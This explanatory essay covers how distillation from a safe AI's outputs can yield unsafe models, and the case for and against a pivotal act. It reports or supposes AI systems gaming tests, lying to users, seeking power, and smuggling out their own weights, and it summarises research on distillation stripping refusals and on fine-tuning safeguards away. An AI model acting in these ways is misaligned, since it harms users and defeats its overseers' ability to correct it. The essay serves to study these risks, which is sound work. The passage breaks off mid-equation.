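# How a Safe AI's Outputs Can Train Unsafe Ones, and the Case For and Against a Pivotal Act

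## Why one safe system does not make the others safe

In artificial intelligence, proliferation is the spread of a capability from the first developer to reach it to others. A developer who builds a safe system has made only that system safe. Other developers can train their own systems on its outputs, steal it, or work out its methods for themselves, and their versions may behave quite differently. For this reason, the blogger dynomight suspects in *The second system problem* that aligning one AI is only the start of the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) went further in *AGI Ruin*, arguing that the first safe system would have to perform a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops anyone from building a catastrophic AI.

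### The basic terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. DeepMind's AlphaGo Master outplayed the strongest human Go players so thoroughly that Ke Jie, one of them, called it a god of the game, but it could only play Go. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, asks readers to imagine that kind of superiority across most fields at once. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a less demanding term for an AI that can do most intellectual work at human level or above. Writers do not distinguish the two terms consistently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) puts AGI level with the most competent humans, and superintelligence perhaps as far ahead of us as we are of frogs. An earlier paper by two of the same authors, *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum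 and Dung, 2025), used "AGI" for a system much better than humans at every kind of intellectual work.

An AI is *aligned* when its aims and conduct match what its developers, or humanity at large, intend. A misaligned AI asked to fix a program that fails its tests might instead rewrite the tests so that they always pass. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that current models tend to take shortcuts like this and to lie to users, despite developers' efforts to stop them. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

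*Safeguards* are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic sells its model Claude Fable 5.2 with filters that send many questions about biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page. A model can have strong safeguards without being well aligned, and vice versa. Developers can also release the same base model with different safeguards. Two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, share a base model, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable went on general sale with conservative restrictions, while Mythos, which lacks those restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity, went to a small group of partners.

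A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and cannot take them back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that once weights are released, the risks spread irreversibly across borders, and that users can remove the safeguards relatively easily.

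Most of the strongest models reach the public as a *paid service* instead. The customer sends text over the internet to a model running on computers the customer does not control, and receives only the answer. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent and $40 per million received. The developer can monitor how the model is used and intervene. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, requires security teams to apply for advanced cyber capabilities, and temporarily withdrew Fable 5 from all customers in 2026. But the developer still has to send the model's answers to customers, because those answers are the product it sells.

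### The argument in four steps

The path from one safe system to a catastrophe runs as follows.

1. Someone builds a very capable AI that is safe.
2. Its outputs, its weights or the methods behind it help others build comparable systems.
3. Some of those systems are not safe.
4. One unsafe system is enough for a catastrophe, unless something stops it.

Yudkowsky grants step 1 for the sake of argument, though he does not think anyone is on course to build such an AI in time. His standard for success is also much lower than the word "safe" suggests. He would accept a powerful AI that carried out its task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

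Other developers can benefit from the leader's work in several ways. They can train a model on the answers of the leader's model, which is called distillation. They can also download published weights, steal unpublished ones, or read and repeat the leader's research. Yudkowsky's version of the argument relies only on hardware and research. Because the chips that run AI are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, he guessed that five other actors would be able to destroy the world two years after the first one could. If he is right, copying from outputs only helps others reach that point sooner, and a developer who prevented it would delay the danger but not remove it.

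Differences among the people building later systems may be enough to make some of those systems unsafe. Nielsen expects militaries, open-source groups and idealists who value truth for its own sake to disagree with today's companies about which knowledge an AI should withhold. He also cites an experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. Developers could also make a system unsafe through carelessness. dynomight notes that the worry would shrink if the most effective safe AI turned out to be as capable as the most effective AI anyone can build. Developers would then gain nothing by leaving safety out, though some could still get it wrong. If safety does reduce performance, some competitor will probably leave it out.

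Step 4 rests partly on simple arithmetic. If each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of producing a catastrophic system, the probability that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the overall risk is about 26 percent with six developers and about 79 percent with thirty. Real developers are not independent. They use similar methods and may well succeed or fail together, in which case the overall risk grows more slowly as developers are added. A safe system lowers that risk only if it reduces the number of other developers who reach a dangerous capability or makes each of them less likely to cause a catastrophe.

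Yudkowsky makes the same point with the example of a sponge. A sponge is very safe, but building one does nothing to stop Facebook AI Research, his usual example of a rival, from destroying the world when it catches up six months later. To prevent such an outcome, Scher and colleagues want an international agreement that halts development everywhere, because they think a country that paused alone would merely be waiting for the next one to catch up. Nielsen thinks the sceptics' best reply is that police, regulators and other institutions, helped by superintelligent AI, will deal with new dangers as they have dealt with old ones. But he doubts that institutions can adapt quickly enough.

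As of December 2026, the full scenario is still hypothetical. Anthropic does not release the weights of Fable 5.2, the strongest model on general sale, and keeps the related Mythos 5.2 off general sale. Open-weight models trail by about three months on the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects. That is impressive but far from superintelligence, which would mean beating the best humans at nearly everything. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers believe AGI has already arrived. Still, nobody has shown a system to be both superintelligent and safe, and Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values.

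### Two meanings of "less aligned"

Someone who calls a copied model "less aligned" than the original may mean that it obeys malicious users, or that it pursues aims nobody chose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), distinguishes these cases by who the adversary is. In *misuse*, the adversary is the user, who deliberately has the AI cause harm against the developer's wishes, for example by using it to attack critical infrastructure. In *misalignment*, the adversary is the AI, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. It might, for instance, give confident answers that pass human checks even though it has the information to tell that they are wrong. The paper uses "knowingly" very broadly, to cover even a bias that training has instilled. Misuse and misalignment can also occur together, since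 a misaligned AI could recruit a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights.

Reducing one of these two failings can worsen the other. A would-be dictator has little use for an AGI that ignores orders, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that catastrophic misuse requires a system aligned well enough to do reliably what its operator wants, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly make such misuse easier. By the same reasoning, a copy without its safeguards may obey whoever is using it more readily than the original would, and it can be very dangerous even if it has no aim of its own.

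The case for fearing a misaligned system is different, and rests on what philosophers call instrumental convergence. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a sufficiently capable AI with almost any unintended goal would have a reason to acquire them and to keep humans from interfering. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend this reasoning against two objections. The first, from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, is that extreme power does not generally serve a goal better than moderate power, especially given the downsides of seizing it. They reply that the downsides would be small for an AI far superior to humans, and that an AI whose goal had no limit in time or space would keep benefiting from more power. The second objection is that an AGI might act from many habits, each triggered by particular situations, and never pursue one goal consistently. They reply that planning is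 too useful for a capable AI to lack, and that an AI that plans will recognize that power is useful. They claim only that the argument is credible, and say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

Steps 1 and 2 are the same for every danger. Steps 3 and 4 differ, and which of them has stronger evidence depends on the danger. For misuse, there is already good evidence, including Esvelt's experiment, that unsafe systems will follow safe ones. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also records that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. It is much less certain that one malicious person with such a model could cause a catastrophe that the rest of society failed to contain.

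For misalignment, most of the uncertainty is in step 3. In tests, models have lied and gamed their tasks, but that is far from showing that a copy of a safe model would pursue its own aims on a catastrophic scale. If a copy did so and was superintelligent, step 4 would need little further support, since few people expect to beat an adversary that out-thinks them at everything.

Yudkowsky's argument concerns misalignment. In his example, a rival research laboratory that doesn't want to hurt anyone catches up with the leader and builds something it cannot control. Current demonstrations that a copied model will explain how to make a pathogen are alarming for other reasons, but they are weak evidence for his version of step 3. Vetting customers, an obvious remedy for misuse, keeps a dangerous model away from people with bad intentions but doesn't stop a well-meaning laboratory from training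 a dangerous model of its own.

Writers disagree about how much weight each danger deserves. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive even unprecedented catastrophes from misuse, and regard AI that permanently disempowers humans as the greater and less reversible risk. Nielsen considers this emphasis on rogue AI a mistake. He thinks the danger comes from the power that superintelligence confers, whether people or machines wield it. He would expect instability even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, because the owners would have different and sometimes conflicting aims.

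## How one model's outputs train another

In distillation, the model that learns is the student, and the model whose outputs it learns from is the teacher. Developers mostly apply the method to their own models, to turn a large and expensive one into something smaller and cheaper. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes it as common in the training of this year's leading models. Whoever owns the teacher, the steps are roughly these:

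1. Choose prompts. The developer collects or writes questions that call for the skill it wants, such as competition mathematics problems.
2. Collect answers. It sends each prompt to the teacher and stores the reply, usually throwing out garbled ones.
3. Train the student. The student receives a prompt and the start of the teacher's answer, and predicts the next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual token more probable, and moves on to the token after it.
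4. Test the student on questions that were not in the training data.

The student usually starts as a base model already trained on a vast amount of text, and distillation adds a short period of further training.

### Matching probabilities and matching text

Before it writes a token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, added an adjustable "temperature" *T* to it:

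*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of option *i*. At *T* = 1 this gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher temperature flattens them, so that the unlikely options show up more. The student computes its own probabilities *q*ᵢ at the same temperature, and training minimizes the loss

*L*(probabilities) = −*T*² Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The factor *T*² is there because a high temperature weakens the training signal by about that much. Restoring it keeps this loss in balance with any other the developer uses alongside it, such as one for getting the true answer right.

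The relative probabilities a classifier gives to unlikely answers reflect how it generalizes. Hinton and his colleagues, who worked with image and speech recognition, gave the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier gives it only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far larger chance than of being a carrot. In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors, while a small one made 146 with ordinary training and 74 after distillation from the large one. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned the shape from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits.

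Someone who sees only the teacher's text has to use a simpler loss:

*L*(text) = −log *q*(*y*)

where *y* is the token the teacher wrote. The losses for all the tokens in an answer add up. Developers use the same loss when they train a model on human writing.

A small example shows what is lost. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and both models have to complete "The sunset was ...". The corrections in the table show how training pushes the student's scores at temperature 1. Each correction is the target minus the student's probability.

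| | "red" | "orange" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Student's probability | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Correction from the teacher's probabilities | 0 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Correction if the teacher writes "red" | +0.30 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

The usual measure of the distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ). For this student it is 0.70 ln(0.70/0.70) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.25) = 0 + 0.402 − 0.080 = 0.322. A perfect copy would score zero. At temperature 1, minimizing the loss on probabilities is equivalent to minimizing this divergence.

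If the buyer sees only the word "red", the student's text loss is −ln 0.70 = 0.357. A perfect copy of the teacher would have the same loss, so the buyer can't tell from this one word that the student has confused orange with green. Training on "red" even slightly lowers the student's probability for "orange", which is already far too low.

Using more samples fixes this. If the teacher samples its words from its probabilities, the average text loss over many tries is 1.068 for this student and 0.746 for a perfect copy. The difference is the divergence, 0.322, and the average correction is the one in the third row. Text therefore carries the same information as the probabilities, but it is noisy and many samples are needed to recover it. In a hundred samples, "green" would appear about five times, give or take two, and estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million word would take millions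 of samples. If the service always returned its most probable word, the buyer would see "red" every time.

Sellers hide most of the probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation in Hinton's sense is impossible through commercial services because they do not return the necessary information. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* that many services return scores for at most the top 5 or 20 tokens. To test how much protection this gives, they started with a small model whose score on grade-school word problems had risen from 4.0 to 44.6 percent with extra training. They then used it as a teacher to pass the gain on to a fresh copy of the original model. Matching the teacher's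 top token scores recovered 12 percent of the gain, matching its full probabilities recovered 56 percent, and training on solutions it had written out recovered 96 percent.

Plain text beat full probabilities, which is surprising after the sunset example. This is probably because the students who saw probabilities saw them only for the wording of the problems, whereas the written solutions showed the steps. The full-probability student had closed 99 percent of the measured divergence but still lacked nearly half the skill. Teacher and student shared a base model here, which makes copying about as easy as it can be. Even so, hiding the probabilities protects little if the seller supplies worked solutions.

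### What else the outputs are good for

Worked solutions matter so much because a model can learn almost nothing about how to solve a problem from a bare answer like "17". A *reasoning trace*, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer, can be thousands of tokens long. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested the effect of traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash by training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, or weights, on them. The model's score on grade-school problems rose from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent, depending on the teacher, compared with 3.4 percent after training on questions and answers alone. The traces helped much less on a harder set of competition problems, where the model scored 12 to 16 percent with them and 11 percent with only questions and answers. Summaries of the reasoning, which some services show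 in place of the full trace, still helped somewhat.

The teacher can also mark the student's work. A student that trains only on the teacher's writing never practises continuing from its own mistakes, and this is the mismatch that *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) describes. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the answer and the teacher rates every token of it. The loss on each token, in the common version that *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, is

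log *q*(*y*) − log *p*(*y*)

where *y* is now the student's own token. The loss is high wherever the student was confident and the teacher would not have been. To use it, a developer needs the teacher's probabilities, and in the training software that *Miles v0.1* (2026) documents, the two models must also cut text into tokens in the same way. An open-weight teacher can meet both conditions, but most paid services cannot.

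A developer needs only text to have a teacher model grade whole answers: it sends the teacher an answer with a list of criteria and asks for a score. In *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026), five leading models rated passages in 10,000 documents by how much attention readers would pay to them, and an 8-billion-parameter student trained only on those ratings. The student kept 90 percent of the five models' joint advantage over a simple baseline and matched the best single model. A student with 150 million parameters kept 63 percent. This was one narrow task, and rating work is a different skill from doing it. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert (posting as natolambert) doubts that copiers gain much from using the strongest models as graders during reinforcement learning, because graders are messy and would cost an enormous amount to run.

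*Reinforcement learning*, or RL, is training by trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. RL needs many problems, which a capable model can write. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that copiers of its model Claude sought tens of thousands of such problems, among other things. When the teacher model supplies only the problems, the student model learns the skill from its own attempts.

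Finally, a developer can have the model write software for the training pipeline, such as data filters, answer checkers and simulated workplaces for agents to practise in. None of that code has to enter the student's training data, so this isn't distillation, and the limits on distillation don't apply. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) expected AI help with AI research to become important within a few years, though mainly for the leading companies, which can run the most copies of the best models.

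### From copied style to copied skill

The first attempts at imitation were disappointing. In early 2023, developers trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models nearly equalled it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own imitators, using base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's writing. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

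But the imitators did poorly on factual tests. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that Wikipedia can answer, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20, and after broad imitation it scored 15. ChatGPT scored 31. The imitators had learned ChatGPT's manner, including when to use lists and how to sound authoritative, and raters without expertise missed their errors. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a modest amount of further training mostly teaches a model to draw on what it already knows.

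Two of the paper's other results have held up better than the claim in its title. Imitation did work when it was narrow. Training on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples in the style of Natural Questions raised the same base model's score from 20 to 27. Using a larger base model also helped far more than adding imitation data.

By 2025, developers had better base models and reasoning traces to copy. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a large model, R1, to reason by reinforcement learning, then trained six smaller open models on 800,000 samples that R1 had generated. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also reports a control in which the company trained the same kind of 32-billion-parameter base model with over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher. At about the same time, in *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues tried to find out how little data was needed. They gathered 59,029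 questions, collected reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and kept 1,000 questions with their traces. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

| Model | Samples from a teacher | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | – | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled from R1, 32 billion parameters | 800,000 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
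| Distilled from R1, 7 billion | 800,000 | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled from R1, 1.5 billion | 800,000 | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only, 32 billion | none | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the teacher | – | 60.0% | not tested |
| s1, 32 billion | 1,000 | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| The model s1 started from | none | 26.7% | 49.0% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, of which s1 solved 17, its teacher solved 18, and the starting model solved 8. Some of s1's score comes from a trick used when running the model, in which software appends the word "Wait" when the model is about to stop, so that it continues. Without the trick, s1 solved 15.

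DeepSeek's control is the row most relevant to worries about proliferation. Copying R1 improved the 32-billion-parameter model much more than its own trial and error did, and used far less computing. The old problem persists in the smallest student, which has 1.5 billion parameters. It beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME, where GPT-4o scored 9.3 percent, but scored only 33.8 percent on the science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9 percent.

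These results contradict Gudibande and colleagues less than they may seem to. They wrote that closing the gap would take either an unwieldy amount of data or a more capable base model, and s1 started from a more capable base model. The 1,000 traces it was trained on are unlikely to have taught it much mathematics, especially since a grader judged only 53.6 percent of them correct. More plausibly, they taught it to work at length and check itself, using mathematics it had already learned.

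### What the student needs, and where copying stops

A good base model is therefore the main requirement, followed by the prompts. Muennighoff and colleagues dropped every question that either of two existing models could already solve, then chose from the rest across 50 subject areas. Selecting questions by a single criterion, or at random, lowered AIME scores by about 30 points on average, while using all 59,000 questions brought no substantial gain. For full-scale models, Lambert says the usual number is around a million prompts and that getting them is often the hardest part of the job.

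The student's own size and training set limits too. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured them with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of data, letting students see full probabilities. They scored each model by its loss on real text, meaning how badly it predicts the next token on average, and fitted this law:

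*L*ₛ = *L*ₜ + *g* · (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^γ

with *g* = *L*ₜ^(−*c*₀) · (1 + (*L*ₜ/(*d*₁*L*₀))^(1/*f*₁))^(−*c*₁*f*₁)

*L*ₛ is the student's loss and *L*ₜ the teacher's. *N* is the student's number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens it trains on, and *L*₀ the loss it would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of data. The remaining letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. The student ends up with the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. A bigger student or more data shrinks the penalty. A better teacher raises it, because *g* grows as *L*ₜ falls. Beyond some point the penalty grows faster than the teacher's loss falls, so a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the *capacity gap*.

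The law also implies that a developer who must first train the teacher and wants only one student will always get a better model from ordinary training with the same amount of computing. If the teacher already exists, distillation gives the better model up to an amount of computing that grows with the size of the student. A company that copies a rival's model benefits from this second case, because the rival has already trained the teacher.

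It is less clear how far the capacity gap applies to reasoning traces. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found the gap in some settings, but its effects varied by task. Still, it seems well established that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) cites several such results and proposes choosing a teacher by how varied its answers are and how well they suit the student. Lambert reports that the teams behind two leading open training recipes struggled to use the strongest models, and that a smaller, unexpected model was often the best teacher.

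Training a model on another model's answers can fail to improve it, and can even remove skill it already had. For *DistillGuard* (2026), researchers trained a capable 7-billion-parameter model on the answers of a related 14-billion-parameter model, and its score on a mathematics test fell from 68.4 to 67.8 percent. When they removed the reasoning from the answers, the score fell to 31.4 percent. A good headline benchmark score can also hide losses. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) calls distillation a "lossy projection" and recommends that developers report what the student model can no longer do.

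Epoch AI looked at companies trying to keep pace with leaders that have about ten times their computing power. It guessed, from what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation cuts the computing they need several-fold, but less than tenfold. The reduction can be much greater for a single narrow skill. Distillation also needs only a modest amount of data, and about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1.

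Opinions differ on whether copying is getting easier. Lambert thinks copying matters less than it did, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance, and a student model has to do that learning on its own attempts. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* says that distilling what a model learned by reinforcement learning is "much, much cheaper" than the learning itself. Redwood is less sure about the broad knowledge a model gains in pretraining, and doubts that anyone could reproduce GPT-4.5's base model from its outputs with a fifth of the original compute. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Redwood has in mind a developer copying its own model, with access to every trace and often the same base model to train. Lambert is describing outsiders who must extract reasoning from a service that hides it. DeepSeek's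 control supports Redwood's view for developers with full access. For outsiders, Lambert's account of the remaining work (filtering, more data, extensive reinforcement learning) is probably the better guide.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Gudibande and colleagues thought imitators were "roughly upper-bounded" by the model they copied. The scaling law implies the same limit, since the penalty it adds to the teacher's loss is never negative. Yet some of the students that Busbridge and colleagues trained beat their teachers. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) also reports improving a 1.7-billion-parameter model with teachers that were smaller or had trained on less data. The researchers found the best mixture of the teacher's predictions and real text in each case, so the student could also learn from the real text.

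*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports the clearest recent case. An 8-billion-parameter student averaged 76.1 percent over six benchmarks, against 73.8 for its 30-billion-parameter teacher. The student was trained with a modified form of on-policy distillation, but with the plain form it scored below the teacher. The difference in size somewhat overstates the result, because the teacher uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token. Among commercial models, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was at one point ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and Interconnects attributes much of that lead to good distillation from Opus.

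A student comes out ahead overall only if its gains on the questions where it is already better exceed its losses on the rest. *Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (2026) proves a version of this. The advantage has to come from a source such as other data, several teachers, a filter that keeps only the teacher's best work, or the student's own practice. Averages can also mislead. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) found cases in which a distilled model did better with few attempts at each problem but worse with many. Such a student has become more reliable on what it could already do, but no longer solves some problems it used to solve occasionally.

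All of these margins are small, and every teacher in these experiments was well short of superintelligence. With a superintelligent teacher, the capacity gap would be the best reason to expect copying to fall short. A student far weaker than its teacher may learn little from work it cannot follow, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller kept the same broad range of abilities. DeepSeek's researchers thought that distillation was economical, but that going beyond human intelligence might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. On this evidence, the first to copy a superintelligence would be the few developers who already had a base model close to the leader's.

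But a student model trained on a superintelligence's outputs could fall well short of its teacher and still outdo every human at work that matters. In fields where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming, the student could then keep improving through reinforcement learning without the teacher. The superintelligence's most valuable output might be a better training algorithm rather than training data. A customer could run that algorithm on a model of any size, so the capacity gap between teacher and student would not apply.

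## Why capability can be copied without safety

A student that falls a little short of its teacher in skill may fall much further short in safety. The training loss measures only how well the student predicts the teacher's words on the prompts that the copier chose to send. If *D* is that set of prompts, training minimizes

(1/|*D*|) Σ *L*(*x*), summed over the prompts *x* in *D*

and a prompt outside *D* doesn't appear in the sum at all. A copier who wants a good programmer fills *D* with programming problems. Two students that write the same code then get the same loss, even if one of them would also help a stranger poison a reservoir. What a student does with such a request depends on its base model, on how its training happens to generalize, and on what the copier does next.

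### What the copier leaves out

People who train a model on another model's outputs have little reason to collect refusals. "I can't help with that" doesn't help teach a model mathematics, for example, and a copier who selects answers for quality will discard it along with the garbled ones. Training on outputs also doesn't copy a commercial model's safety filters, because they are separate software on the seller's computers.

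A student whose base model had no safety training therefore rarely refuses to start with, and its training data contains no refusals to imitate. A student that already refuses harmful requests can start to refuse them less often. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained small chat models from three families on a standard set of harmless instructions, with a larger model of the same family as teacher. For comparison, they also trained the small models on the set's own reference answers, without a teacher. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

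| Student and test | Before | After training without a teacher | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |

Every student got worse, but in half the rows, training without a teacher did slightly more damage than distillation. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from further training of any kind. Formatting also had a large effect. Without the special markers that separate a user's words from the model's, Gemma's rise on SORRY-Bench shrank from 35 points to 3. On another test, AdvBench, the distilled students still complied with fewer than 6 percent of requests, which suggests their refusals had weakened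 unevenly rather than disappeared.

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), researchers trained a Llama model on the answers of Meditron, a medical model, then gave 50 harmful medical prompts to the trained model, Meditron and the original Llama. The trained model gave unsafe answers to 43 prompts, more than either Meditron (33) or the original Llama (23). However, Meditron had little safety to pass on, since it gave unsafe answers to most of the prompts itself.

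The same thing can happen with subtler kinds of good behaviour. *DART* (2026) aimed to train a model to judge when demographic differences justify different treatment. The student model learned its teacher's reasoning but not the restraint that had kept the teacher's answers safe. The paper hypothesises that distillation passes on explicit knowledge of a task but loses unstated constraints. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) covers eight methods of training a model not to rely on misleading correlations. Ordinary distillation did not reliably preserve the correction, and many students relied on those correlations more than their teachers did. The correction carried over best when teacher and student were similar in size, which is a problem for compressing a very large model into a much smaller one.

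Even when a student model does refuse, its decision may depend on superficial features of its reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 sometimes decided whether to refuse in the first sentence of its reasoning, and that two openings with much the same meaning could lead to opposite decisions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B decided gradually over the whole trace. The researchers suggest that a student trained to imitate reasoning traces may learn to write text that looks like deliberation without using it to decide. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways.

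### Retraining, and skills with two uses

Even if the teacher's safety passed to the student, anyone with the student's weights could train it away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI on gpt-oss before the company released it. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusals fell to nearly zero while its scores on general tests held up. Removing refusals does not by itself add skills. Even after the researchers added specialist training in biology and cybersecurity, the model remained weaker overall than OpenAI's o3.

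A developer who controls a model's weights can also add safety. *SafeSteer* (2026) altered a teacher model to refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests, and distilled safety from it into students that did not refuse harmless requests excessively. Copiers can therefore train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but some will not want to.

Letting a model answer only harmless questions may not prevent its dangerous capabilities from being copied. Yudkowsky argues that you can't build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones, because any algorithm that drives red cars also drives blue cars. He thinks the best methods for solving the problems we want solved readily extend to problems we'd rather leave unsolved. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in copied models. Training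 an open model on a guarded model's harmless answers closed about 40 percent of the gap in hazardous capability between the open model and an unrestricted leading one, and answers from stronger guarded models closed more of it.

However, copying a model's harmless answers may not pass on all of its dangerous abilities, because a hazardous task may call for knowledge that harmless tasks never touch. Moonshot's Kimi K3 may be an example. When Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its ability to write software exploits, it scored 32 percent, against about 76 percent for the leading US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* conjectures that K3 learned largely from Claude's answers, and that Anthropic's filters had kept advanced offensive work out of them. That may be right, but a weaker model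 would also tend to fall furthest behind on the hardest tasks. K3 was also far from harmless, since *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also pick up traits from its teacher that nobody meant to pass on. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a student on the numbers, and the student came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

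The shared base matters for a mathematical reason. In simplified form, let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from, and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after it acquires the trait. If Δ is small, the two models' outputs on any given prompt differ by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how much each output changes when each weight changes. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

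Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖²

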